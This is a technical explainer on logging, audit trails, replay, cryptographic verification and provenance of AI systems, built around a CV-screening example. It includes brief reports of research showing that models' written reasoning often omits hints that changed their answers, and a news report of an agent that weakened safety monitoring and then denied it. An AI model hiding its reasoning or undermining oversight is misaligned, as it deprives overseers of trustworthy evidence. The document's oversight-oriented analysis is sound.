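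The European draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An authority or provider must be able to use this account to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Where a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the draft requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so if a two-page CV yields only one page of text, the missing page could be worth logging.

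CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European edition of the international draft, lists three groups of triggers for a log entry: events in operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests; results of automated monitoring, such as signs of bias or of a drop in performance over time; and human oversight. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what they should log until the system is running, and logging adds cost and complexity and can slow the system down.

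### What the log of one score should contain

Neither Article 12 nor the lists of triggers amount to a complete recipe for a system built on a language model. To reconstruct the applicant's score, a checker would need at least these items, all under one identifier for the application:

| Item | In the applicant's case | What a checker could not find out without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The PDF she sent and the text that the software extracted from it | Whether the software lost a page |
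| Prompt template | The vendor's standing instructions to the language model, version 12 | Whether new wording changed the ratings |
| Retrieved documents | The job description that the software looked up and added to the prompt | Whether the software ranked her for the wrong job |
| Model version | The dated name of the language model and the hash of the ranking model | Whether a model changed the night before |
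| Sampling settings | How much randomness the vendor allowed in the model's answers | Whether another attempt would have given another score |
| Tool calls | A request to a program that adds up years of employment, and its reply | Whether the total was wrong before the model saw it |
| Output | The language model's full answer and the final score | Whether the error arose in the answer or in its conversion to a number |
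| Human change | The cut-off of 65, who set it, and any manual re-ranking | Whether a person overrode the software |

The model version needs special care when a supplier hosts the model. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format with one field for the model a program requested and another for the model it actually used. The vendor can fill in the second field only if the supplier's reply identifies the exact version. Both fields are optional, so a log can omit them and still be valid.

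The log must also link to records of how the models were built. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide connects Article 12 to inference logs, which record each use of a model, and to records of training runs and data versions. If the log names ranking model 2.3 and the vendor has given that model's training run a unique identifier, a checker can trace the 62 back to the dataset without career breaks.

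The entries about people are the hardest to get right. A log may record that a recruiter clicked "confirm" beside the rejection, but not whether she opened the CV first. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient because many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system, oversee it and repair its mistakes. The vendor could also log how long she had the CV open, but this would mean monitoring her.

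### Decision provenance: following the data across organisations

In the table, the PDF comes from the employer, the extracted text from the vendor and the rating from the model supplier. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) argued that research on accountability focused too much on individual algorithms and too little on such connections between organisations. Data drives these systems, but each organisation usually loses sight of it after passing it on.

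They proposed decision provenance, which means recording the inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its later effects. The record covers choices people make while designing a system as well as events while it runs. When personal data changes hands, each organisation should record when this happened, who sent and received the data, on what basis, and what conditions apply to its use. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) later included system configurations, business processes and the state of a workflow in the relevant context, so the employer's cut-off would belong in the record too.

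The applicant's data passes from the employer's careers page to the vendor's parser, the program that extracts text from CVs. The text goes to the language model, the model's rating goes to the ranking model, and the score goes back to the employer, whose system sends the rejection. If the parser dropped a page, an expert who inspected only the language model would find nothing wrong, because the model gave a reasonable rating to the text it received. A record of the data flow would show two pages arriving at the parser and one leaving it.

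Singh and colleagues presented decision provenance as a concept that needed further research, not as a working system. A practical difficulty is that each company must record its part in a form that the others can link to their own records. If the vendor and the employer use different identifiers for the same application, nobody can join their logs.

### Reconstructing the 62

Suppose the applicant complains four months after the rejection. The vendor still has the log, her original PDF and the earlier versions of its programs. An engineer looks up the application's identifier and replays the scoring, which means running the logged input through the software again. She first uses exactly the versions and settings in the log, to check that the replay reproduces the original score. She then puts back one earlier component at a time:

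| Replay | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything as logged | 62 |
| Previous version of the language model | 62 |
| Previous ranking model | 61 |
| Previous prompt template | 62 |
| Previous CV parser | 71 |

The engineer compares the text that the two parsers extracted. The earlier parser kept the second page, which describes six years as a team leader, while the updated one stopped after the first page. The parser update therefore caused the low score. The rejection also depended on the employer raising the cut-off from 60 to 65, because a 62 would have passed before. Undoing either change would have prevented the rejection. The replay shows what each change did, but not whether the vendor or the employer should be held responsible for the result.

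This reconstruction depends on what the vendor kept. If it had logged only the extracted text, the second page would have been lost before logging, and no replay could have recovered it. The earlier parser must also still run on current computers, and the supplier must still offer the old language model. Replacing one component at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two updates are combined, so an engineer who finds nothing should also test combinations.

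### Why a replay can give a different answer

Even with identical inputs and versions, a replay may not return exactly 62. One reason is sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program around it picks one. The temperature setting controls how often the program picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, which removes deliberate randomness. At higher temperatures, the log must also include the random seed.

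Rounding is another reason, because it makes the sums depend slightly on the order of additions, as in training. The difference is normally too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can decide which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

The order of the sums often depends on other customers' requests. The supplier's computers save time by processing many requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how they divide the calculations. The applicant's rating could therefore depend very slightly on how busy the supplier was that morning. The vendor cannot log this because it never sees the other requests.

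Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

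The researchers rewrote the main calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed processing, with a test job on a smaller model taking 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after they improved one of the calculations. Exact replay is therefore possible, but only if the supplier chooses it and accepts the slowdown, and it may fail on different hardware or software.

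Without exact replay, the engineer can repeat each run, say 20 times. If scores from the logged setup range from 61 to 63, the 71 from the earlier parser is too high to be explained by that variation, but the 61 from the earlier ranking model could be.

### Making changes to a log visible

The vendor has a motive to alter the log if its parser is at fault. US rules address this problem by requiring broker-dealers either to store electronic records on media that cannot be overwritten or to keep an audit trail from which they can recreate the original after a change (*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, 2026). Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act prescribe neither method.

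A hash chain is a cheap way to make changes visible. The program combines each new event with the hash of the previous entry and calculates a new hash from both:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is event number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_i is the resulting hash. Suppose entry 1 records that parser 5.1 converted the CV, entry 2 that the language model rated it, and entry 3 that the score was 62. If the vendor later changes "5.1" to "5.0" in entry 1, the recalculated h_1 no longer matches the stored one. Since h_2 depends on h_1, and h_3 on h_2, the vendor would have to replace all three stored hashes to hide the change.

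The hash chain does not prevent a vendor that controls the entire log from changing one event and recalculating every later hash in seconds. The vendor could also delete the most recent entries, and the remaining chain would still be consistent. Someone else therefore needs a copy of the latest hash. If the vendor sent it to the employer every evening, the employer could detect any later change to that day's entries because the hashes would no longer match.

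Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a hash chain into a more general design with three layers:

- **Capture.** Small add-ons to existing programs report events such as a training run, a new deployment or a request to the model. People enter approvals, exceptions to the rules and formal statements through a separate tool, with the reason and the person responsible.
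- **Store.** The system adds every event to a single file, with a time, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and the hashes that form the chain.
- **Use.** An auditor runs a program that recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that does not match. The auditor can then filter the events to build a timeline for one model or deployment.

Approvals and technical events share one chain, so an auditor could see that the vendor deployed parser 5.1 on Monday, before a manager approved it on Wednesday. The design also lets companies link their logs without sharing them in full. The model supplier could publish a signed reference to one of its entries, with the model version and a hash, and the vendor could include it in its own trail without seeing the rest of the supplier's log.

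The three researchers released a working Python library that covers part of this design, with a short example log. They did not measure how much it slows a system down, how it performs under heavy use or how many alterations it detects, and the bank and hospital incidents in their paper are scenarios rather than trials. They base their conclusion that such trails need only modest effort on how few lines of code the add-ons require. The library's check only recalculates the chain, so it would not detect that somebody had removed the last entries. They suggest signatures and outside time-stamping services as stronger protection.

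### A record is not an explanation

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not that one caused another. The log shows that the parser update came before the score of 62. Only the replay, in which the engineer changed the parser and kept everything else the same, showed that the update lowered the score. Even the replay doesn't explain why the language model weights six years as a team leader so heavily.

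To try to fill this gap, the vendor could log the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, along with the score. The log would then show exactly what the model wrote, for instance "limited leadership experience", but not whether this drove the rating. Researchers have tested whether written reasoning reflects what drives a model's answer by planting influences that they can control.

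In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and others suggested improper access to the solution. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If career breaks influenced CV ratings in the same way, most logged reasons might not mention them.

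Later findings are more favourable for difficult tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2025 that models almost always revealed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, December 2025) found that models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor, and that a monitor that could read the reasoning caught more misbehaviour than one that saw only actions and answers. Newer models have replaced those in all three studies, so the percentages may no longer hold.

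Rating a CV is more like the simple hints than the complicated ones, since a model can lower someone's score for a career break without writing out any calculation. The vendor should log the model's stated reasoning because it can suggest what to test, such as whether adding a career break to the same CV changes its score.

### Logs of AI agents

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. An agent that screens applicants might read the CV, search for the applicant's public profile, have a second agent check her employment dates and then write the rejection. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake can be hard to find after dozens of later actions.

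*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents share the work, no single log contains the complete decision. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that someone has to join logs from different agents and organisations, whose clocks may not be synchronised, to establish who authorised an action and why. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, neither the AI Act nor the US broker-dealer rules settle whether a firm must keep records of an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning.

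Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, designed a record for agents that write code. Each session produces a log of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and replies. When the work is finished, a separate program signs a statement that links the hashes of these logs to the resulting code change and names the person accountable for it. They caution that a valid signature does not show the statement includes every relevant fact. They describe the components but report no use in practice.

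An agent's behaviour depends on its model version, instructions, tools and settings, so a checker needs to know whether the combination in use is the one that passed the tests. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, published in August 2026, examined the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for releasing software and 27 for running models and agents. None recorded a hash of the whole combination by default. Of the 27 model and agent platforms, 16 gave it a fixed version number or name instead.

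Such a label is useful, but it can hide changes. On one platform, a customer's deployments are fixed, but a separate routing rule can send requests to a different model without creating a new deployment. Eight of the 27 model and agent platforms recorded who approved a deployment by default, compared with 13 of the 20 platforms for ordinary software.

The study distinguishes traceability from "justifiability", which means that the evidence available at the time was good enough to permit a release. A justifiability check blocks a release unless the tested files and settings are the ones going into use, the test results came from them and not from a predecessor, and the approval covers them. Such a check would have stopped parser 5.1 in the CV software if the vendor had relied on test results from parser 5.0.

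A second part of the study covered 30 public code repositories, 15 of which had adopted tools for signed attestations. Seven of the 15 published only source code on their release pages, so their attestations could not be checked there. Another seven could be checked, and five of those had attestations that matched the released files. These were ordinary software releases, so the result does not show how well agents' records match their behaviour. A single author carried out the study with AI-assisted grading. A second round of grading, done blind to the first, also found no platform that recorded the full hash by default.

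An agent with access to its own log can change the evidence about itself. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* classes any record that an agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed it is. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, ABC News reported. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend keeping session logs out of the agent's reach. Another program should write them, such as one that sits between the agent and its tools and records everything that passes.

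### Personal data in the logs

A log detailed enough for a replay contains each applicant's entire CV. The GDPR allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a legitimate purpose. Data protection law overrides the AI Act's retention rules where the two conflict, but datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for companies' deletion schedules. An employer that wants to keep full CVs for years in case of a complaint would need a separate justification.

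Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata instead of raw text where possible. Their library records hashes of requests and replies, and hides the optional text preview by default. If investigators need more, the main log can point to a fuller one with stricter access rules, and the system can record everyone who opens it. VDE's *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025) summarises the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 as allowing outsiders access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

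These safeguards limit what a checker can do. A hash of the applicant's CV can prove that a PDF she supplies later is the one the software received, but it cannot restore the PDF if she no longer has it. Removing her name and dates before storage protects her, but it could remove the details that changed her score. The vendor could keep full inputs long enough for most complaints, and only hashes and versions after that.

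If the CV text is part of a chained event, deleting it breaks the hash chain at that point. The vendor can avoid this by storing the CV separately and putting only its hash in the chain. For short, guessable items such as a date of birth, it should add a secret random value before hashing, because otherwise anyone could try every possible date until one matched. When the retention period ends, the vendor can delete the CV and the random value without breaking the chain.

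The logs also record what recruiters do. An entry showing who overrode a score, and after how many seconds, helps establish whether human oversight was real, but an employer could also use it to measure how fast its staff work. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs must not become a pretext for monitoring workers or users.

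## How can a checker tell whether the records are true, or fill the gaps in them?

A signature on the CV vendor's bill of materials shows who made the document and that nobody has changed it since, but the contents can still be false, as with a chained log. If an engineer records that the vendor trained on 1,000,000 CVs when it used only 920,000, the signature will still verify. To test the statement, a checker has to compare it with something the vendor cannot adjust to fit, such as the original CVs, a repeat of the computation or a mathematical proof.

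### Committing to a dataset

An auditor who asks to inspect some of the training data gives the vendor a chance to tidy it first. The vendor can rule this out with a commitment, a short value that fixes the whole dataset without revealing it. One hash of the entire file would serve, but the auditor would then need the entire file to check a single CV against it. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one record at a time:

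1. The vendor hashes every record.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number.
3. It repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root, and publishes it.

With 1,048,576 records (2²⁰), this takes 20 rounds. To show that a CV belongs to the dataset, the vendor gives the auditor the CV and the 20 hashes that its branch was paired with, one from each round. The auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with the published one. If the vendor had changed a single letter of the CV, the roots would differ. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and doubling the dataset adds only one more hash. As with dates of birth in a log, the vendor should add a secret random value to each record before hashing.

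Like a bill signed during training, the root does not show whether the vendor dropped any CVs beforehand. An ordinary Merkle tree also offers no short proof that a record is absent. If the vendor sorts the records before building the tree, it can provide such a proof by showing the two neighbouring records that the missing one would fall between. An applicant who asked the vendor to delete her CV could then check that it is not in the new training set, provided someone has verified the sorting.

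### How many records to inspect

Once the root is public, the auditor can draw records at random and compare each with its source. If a share p of the records is false, a sample of n records contains at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. This chance hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so 300 records are enough for a million CVs or a billion. For a million CVs, the Merkle hashes for the whole sample come to 192 kilobytes.

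Detecting rarer faults takes much larger samples. If only 0.1% of the records are false, an auditor who checks 300 has a 26% chance of finding at least one, and would need to check about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Even with a sample that large, the auditor would almost certainly miss a handful of altered records among a million.

The formula also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false record. An entry stating that an employer hired an applicant looks the same whether or not it is true, so she has to ask the employer. If she can recognise only half of the false records, her chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%. She must also choose the sample after the vendor publishes the root, because a vendor that knew the sample in advance could correct those 300 records and leave the rest.

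Sampling can test the dataset, but it does not show that the model was trained on it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a company could publish a perfectly consistent set of commitments for a training run that never took place. To establish that a computation happened, a checker needs trusted hardware, a repeat of the work or a cryptographic proof.

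### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the computer cannot read or change. Even the vendor's own administrators are locked out. A training run inside one could work like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key at the factory.
2. The vendor loads the training program into the protected area, and the chip hashes it.
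3. The program hashes the dataset, the settings and the finished model.
4. The chip signs all these hashes together.
5. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the program's hash with that of a program she has inspected.

If everything matches, a known program ran on the recorded inputs and produced this model. The checker then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the isolation of the protected area, and her own reading of the program, rather than the vendor or a neutral platform like the one AIBoMGen relies on.

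Vandendriessche and colleagues review three research systems of this kind. Atlas uses Intel's protected environment, TDX, to record training steps and uses of the model in a permanent ledger. Laminator issues signed "property cards" about a model's training and statistical properties. AICert relies on a separate security chip that records which software a computer loaded at startup, and ties the settings, dataset hashes and finished weights to that record. That record shows less about what the software did afterwards.

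Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object mainly that these systems assume almost perfect isolation, although researchers have repeatedly found ways for information to leak out of Intel's protected environments. An attacker who extracted a signing key could sign statements about work that no chip had done. They also note that only a handful of companies make such hardware, which complicates an international agreement whose members do not trust each other's industries. They expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years to reach regulators.

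Attestation needs little extra computation, because the chip trains the model as usual and only has to hash, sign and encrypt as well. The limit on model size therefore comes from the protected hardware available. Vandendriessche and colleagues list cost and dependence on one supplier among the drawbacks, but give no figures for either.

### Re-running part of the training

A checker with suitable computers can repeat some of the training. The trainer saves checkpoints during the run and commits to each one, along with the order of the data, the settings and the random seeds. The checker picks a stretch between two checkpoints at random, loads the first checkpoint, runs the recorded data through the recorded program and compares the result with the second. A match shows that these data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next.

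Re-execution requires no trust in the trainer's hardware, but the trainer has to show its weights and data to the checker. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier re-execution audits for this reason, and because some need as much computing power as the original training. The checker can reduce the computation by repeating only randomly selected stretches of the training run. If a run has 1,000 stretches of equal length, repeating 10 takes about 1% of the original computation. If the trainer invented 20% of the stretches, the checker has an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If the trainer tampered with a single stretch, for instance by adding data that it left out of the record, the chance is only 1%.

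The start of the run needs a separate check. If a company copied another firm's model and recorded it as a random starting point, every later stretch of the run would still match the records. The checker can regenerate the starting weights from the recorded seed and compare them with the first checkpoint.

Rounding makes repeats of the same training run differ slightly even when nobody cheats, so a checker has to allow for small deviations, and a trainer could hide small manipulations among them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want trainers to fix the order of every calculation. They report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight processors by 1.6% to 8.2%.

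Their proposal from June 2026 combines re-running with two other safeguards. Devices on the network cables between the trainer's machines would record hashes of the traffic, so the trainer could not invent the run afterwards. If an auditor challenged a step, the trainer would repeat it on its own computers and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the result fits the commitments and the recorded traffic, so the auditor would never see the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, they estimate that the trainer would pay 2% to 10% extra, or $2–10 million on a run costing $100 million. One copy of the weights would need 810 gigabytes, and keeping copies from the last 100 steps would need 81 terabytes, which is modest for a cluster that can train such a model.

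They have not built the system. They estimate that a first working version would take 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. One is that large models often split single layers across several processors, and making the communication between those processors repeatable with existing software cuts its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many current models depend on at least one of these.

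Checkers can re-run single answers too. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes TOPLOC, which stores a compact summary of a model's intermediate values. Someone with the same weights can later repeat the calculation and check whether the values roughly match.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a single answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing secret inputs such as the model's weights. It could show whether the model supplier switched the language model the night before the applicant's CV arrived. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that the supplier has a motive to use a cheaper model than it advertises. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that a routing service might substitute another model to save money, or an attacker might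 tamper with the answer on its way to the user.

A checker can verify billions of calculations without repeating them. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes a billion steps. The checker can instead choose a random list r of 1,000 numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million steps. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the claimant could not have known r when it produced C. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying such tables, and proofs that the computation was done correctly also rely on random tests that the prover cannot foresee.

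In the CV case, the proof would proceed as follows:

1. The model supplier publishes a commitment to the weights of a particular version.
2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with a fixed rule for every rounding, so that the same input always gives the same result.
3. It runs the converted model on the vendor's request and commits to the intermediate results.
4. It derives the random tests from a hash of these commitments, so that it cannot choose convenient ones, and calculates the answers.
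5. The vendor's software checks these answers against the commitments.

A valid proof shows that the committed model gives this reply to this request. The vendor relies on the cryptography being sound, the checking software being correct, and the published commitment belonging to the version it tested, but it does not have to trust the supplier or its chips.

The time needed to produce these proofs has fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) quotes an extrapolation from such figures of 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs for a reply of 2,000 tokens. The extrapolation repeated both steps for every token, but newer systems can reuse the commitment to the weights and prove many tokens together.

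Two systems published in November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's FlashProve proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Solberg's own system, Sable, proved answers from Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token. His paper supplies most of the figures for both:

| | zkLLM (2024) | Sable (2026) | FlashProve (2026) |
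|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 32 billion | 400.7 billion |
| Speed | Under 15 minutes per pass | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens per second, in batches of 24 requests |
| Size of proof | Under 200 kB | 134.8 MiB | About 18.8 MB |
| Time compared with running the model | – | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The figure of 70 to 95 times comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Both systems used a single graphics processor for these measurements.

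A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices between tokens and the decision to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Even then, FlashProve does not check random choices or detect that somebody cut a reply short. One token could be enough for the CV vendor if the language model answers with a single number from 1 to 10, but a two-page CV and the vendor's instructions may not fit into 1,024 tokens.

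Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose the weights, so he recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove claims only about the whole-number version of a model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Such differences often do not matter, and Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But they can change an applicant's rating from 7 to 6, so the supplier has to serve the whole-number version to customers and the vendor has to test that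 version.

Sable's proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices for computing time, so proving the ratings of 4,000 applicants would cost about $256. The vendor could instead demand proofs for 300 ratings chosen at random, for about $19. If the supplier had used another model for 1% of the 4,000 ratings, the vendor would have a 95% chance of noticing. This works only if the supplier has to deliver every rating before it learns which ones the vendor will check.

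Sampling within the calculation takes even less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate values and reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the model. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model. The sampling proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the weights. A single check can miss a false answer, so the method suits customers who send many requests or can penalise a supplier they catch giving false answers.

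### Proofs about training

Proving a training run is much harder than proving an answer, because each training step involves producing an answer, calculating how every parameter contributed to the error, and updating the parameters. Kaizen, one of the earlier systems that Liang and colleagues list, needed 882 seconds to prove one step of training an image model with 10 million parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proved a step of fine-tuning with a small adapter for models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking 249 seconds for the largest. At that rate, a modest fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days to prove on one processor. Training a large model from scratch takes far more steps, and each one updates all the parameters.

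Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by having the trainer prove a property of the finished model instead of its history. The auditor first decides what to measure, and the trainer commits to the model. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on the texts without revealing its weights.

One proposed measure is the difference in a model's error between two groups of texts. An auditor could choose pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break and have the model supplier prove how much its model's error differs between the CVs with the break and those without. This would show whether the model treats career breaks differently, even if the supplier had kept no record of the employment-gap filter.

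The reported proving time for a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text is 131 seconds. This figure is the sum of separate timings for the main types of calculation, run on artificial numbers, with some of the times estimated from smaller measurements. It does not come from timing one complete proof of a real 13-billion-parameter model, so a finished system could take longer.

### Correct computation on bad inputs

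Suppose the vendor trains its ranking model inside a protected chip, lets an auditor re-run any part of the training, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every score. All these checks could succeed even if the vendor had removed 80,000 CVs before it committed to the dataset. They could also succeed if an employer had no right to pass on its applicants' CVs, because a file's hash doesn't show the terms on which the file was collected. If the CV parser drops an applicant's second page, the proof will still confirm that the language model computed the score correctly from the text it received.

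Vendors can extend the protected part of the process backwards by committing to the raw CVs when they arrive and proving each filtering step. An auditor can then establish that 80,000 CVs were removed and by which rule, but not which CVs arrived in the first place. To check that, the auditor would have to compare the vendor's list with the employers' own files and contracts, which is one reason authorities' right to see data directly remains important.

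Proofs also cannot show whether the measurement was sensible. Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate from their protocol covers one stated score on the chosen texts and does not guarantee a model's safety, provenance or fitness for a particular use.

### Does one model descend from another?

If nobody kept a record, a checker can look for traces of a model's origin in the model itself. If she has the files for both the model and its suspected original, she can compare their numbers. Training usually starts from random values, so two models that different companies trained from scratch have unrelated numbers even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning generally changes each number only a little. If the changes are typically a tenth as large as the numbers, the correlation between the original and the fine-tuned model is about 0.995, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

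A merged model is harder to trace to its sources. If someone takes 60% of each value from one model and 40% from an unrelated one, the result has a correlation of about 0.83 with the first and 0.55 with the second. But people mostly merge models that share an ancestor, so all the correlations are high and it is difficult to tell which of several siblings were merged. Distillation leaves no such correlation. The comparison also assumes that the two models have the same structure, and a maker who wants to hide the relationship can rearrange the file so that a simple comparison fails.

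If a model runs only on its supplier's computers, the checker has to compare its behaviour with that of the model it may be based on. She sends both models the same unusual questions and counts how often their answers are closer than those of unrelated models. This could have been the only way to identify the model behind Composer 2 if the label "kimi-k2p5" had not appeared in its traffic. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence, since two models may give similar answers because they learned from the same web pages or from the outputs of the same third model.

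The error rate that a checker can accept depends on how many candidates she tests. Suppose a test gives a false match for 1% of unrelated pairs of models. If she already suspects one particular parent model, a match is fairly strong evidence. If she instead compares a model with every model on the hosting platform Hugging Face, which has more than two million, she can expect about 20,000 false matches.

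### Was a document in the training data?

A membership test is an attempt to find out whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. It usually relies on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. The loss tends to be lower on text the model was trained on than on similar text it wasn't. To calculate the loss, the checker needs the probability the model assigns to each token, which suppliers of hosted models may not reveal. Liang and colleagues suggest that a supplier could instead prove what the loss is on a text the checker chooses, without handing over the weights.

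A low loss alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data, because common phrases are easy to predict anyway. The test works best for text that appeared many times in the training data, since a document that appeared only once may leave almost no detectable trace in a large model.

Suppose a test flags 60% of the documents in the training data and 40% of comparable documents outside it. The applicant wants to know whether the supplier trained its model on an old CV of hers, and thinks either answer equally likely. If the test flags the CV, the probability that it was used rises only from 50% to 60%. An employer that tests 1,000 of its CVs can get a much clearer answer. The test should flag about 600 of them if the supplier used them all and about 400 if it used none. If the test's errors are independent, chance would typically move either number by only about 15, so the employer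 could easily tell the two cases apart.

That calculation fails if the comparison documents differ in some other way. If the checker compares CVs from 2023 with CVs from 2026, the newer ones mention jobs and software that don't appear in the model's training data. The model will predict the newer CVs worse whether or not it trained on the older ones, so the test will measure the CVs' age.

Someone who expects a dispute can plant evidence in advance. A website owner could write 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, choose one at random and publish only that one. A model that was never trained on the published version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than the other 999, so the false-positive rate is known exactly. The chance of detection depends on how often the model was trained on the sentence and whether a filter removed it first.

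### Inferring missing metadata

Uploaders often leave out basic facts even when they have no reason to hide them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,133 language models that were on Hugging Face in January 2025. More than half lacked a licence or a statement of how the uploader had derived the model from its parent.

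Their method, SemFin, infers the missing entries from a model's configuration file and the tags its uploader attached. Nearly every such model comes with a configuration file, which software needs to load the model. The names of the settings in this file differ between kinds of model. A compressed model, for example, usually has settings for the number of bits. A classifier learns which combinations of setting names and tags go with which entry. The researchers removed tags that stated the answer outright.

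They tested the classifier on models whose entries were known. The second column below gives the share of all models that it classified correctly. The third gives each category equal weight, so it shows how well the method copes with rare ones:

| Missing entry | Correct overall | Average across categories |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | 98.9% | 78.5% |
| Type of model | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Task | 93.4% | 77.9% |
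| How the uploader derived it | 91.4% | 66.7% |
| Licence | 78.6% | 57.3% |

Giving rare categories more weight in training improved the results for them but worsened the results for common ones. For the method of derivation, the average across categories rose to 82.3%, while the overall share correct fell to 77.3%.

Filling the gaps raised the number of chains in which every step had a known method of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. The share of licence patterns with a conflict, such as a commercial licence on a model whose parent forbade commercial use, rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. But errors accumulate along a chain. If SemFin fills in three steps and its errors are independent, all three methods are right about 76% of the time, and all three licences about 49%.

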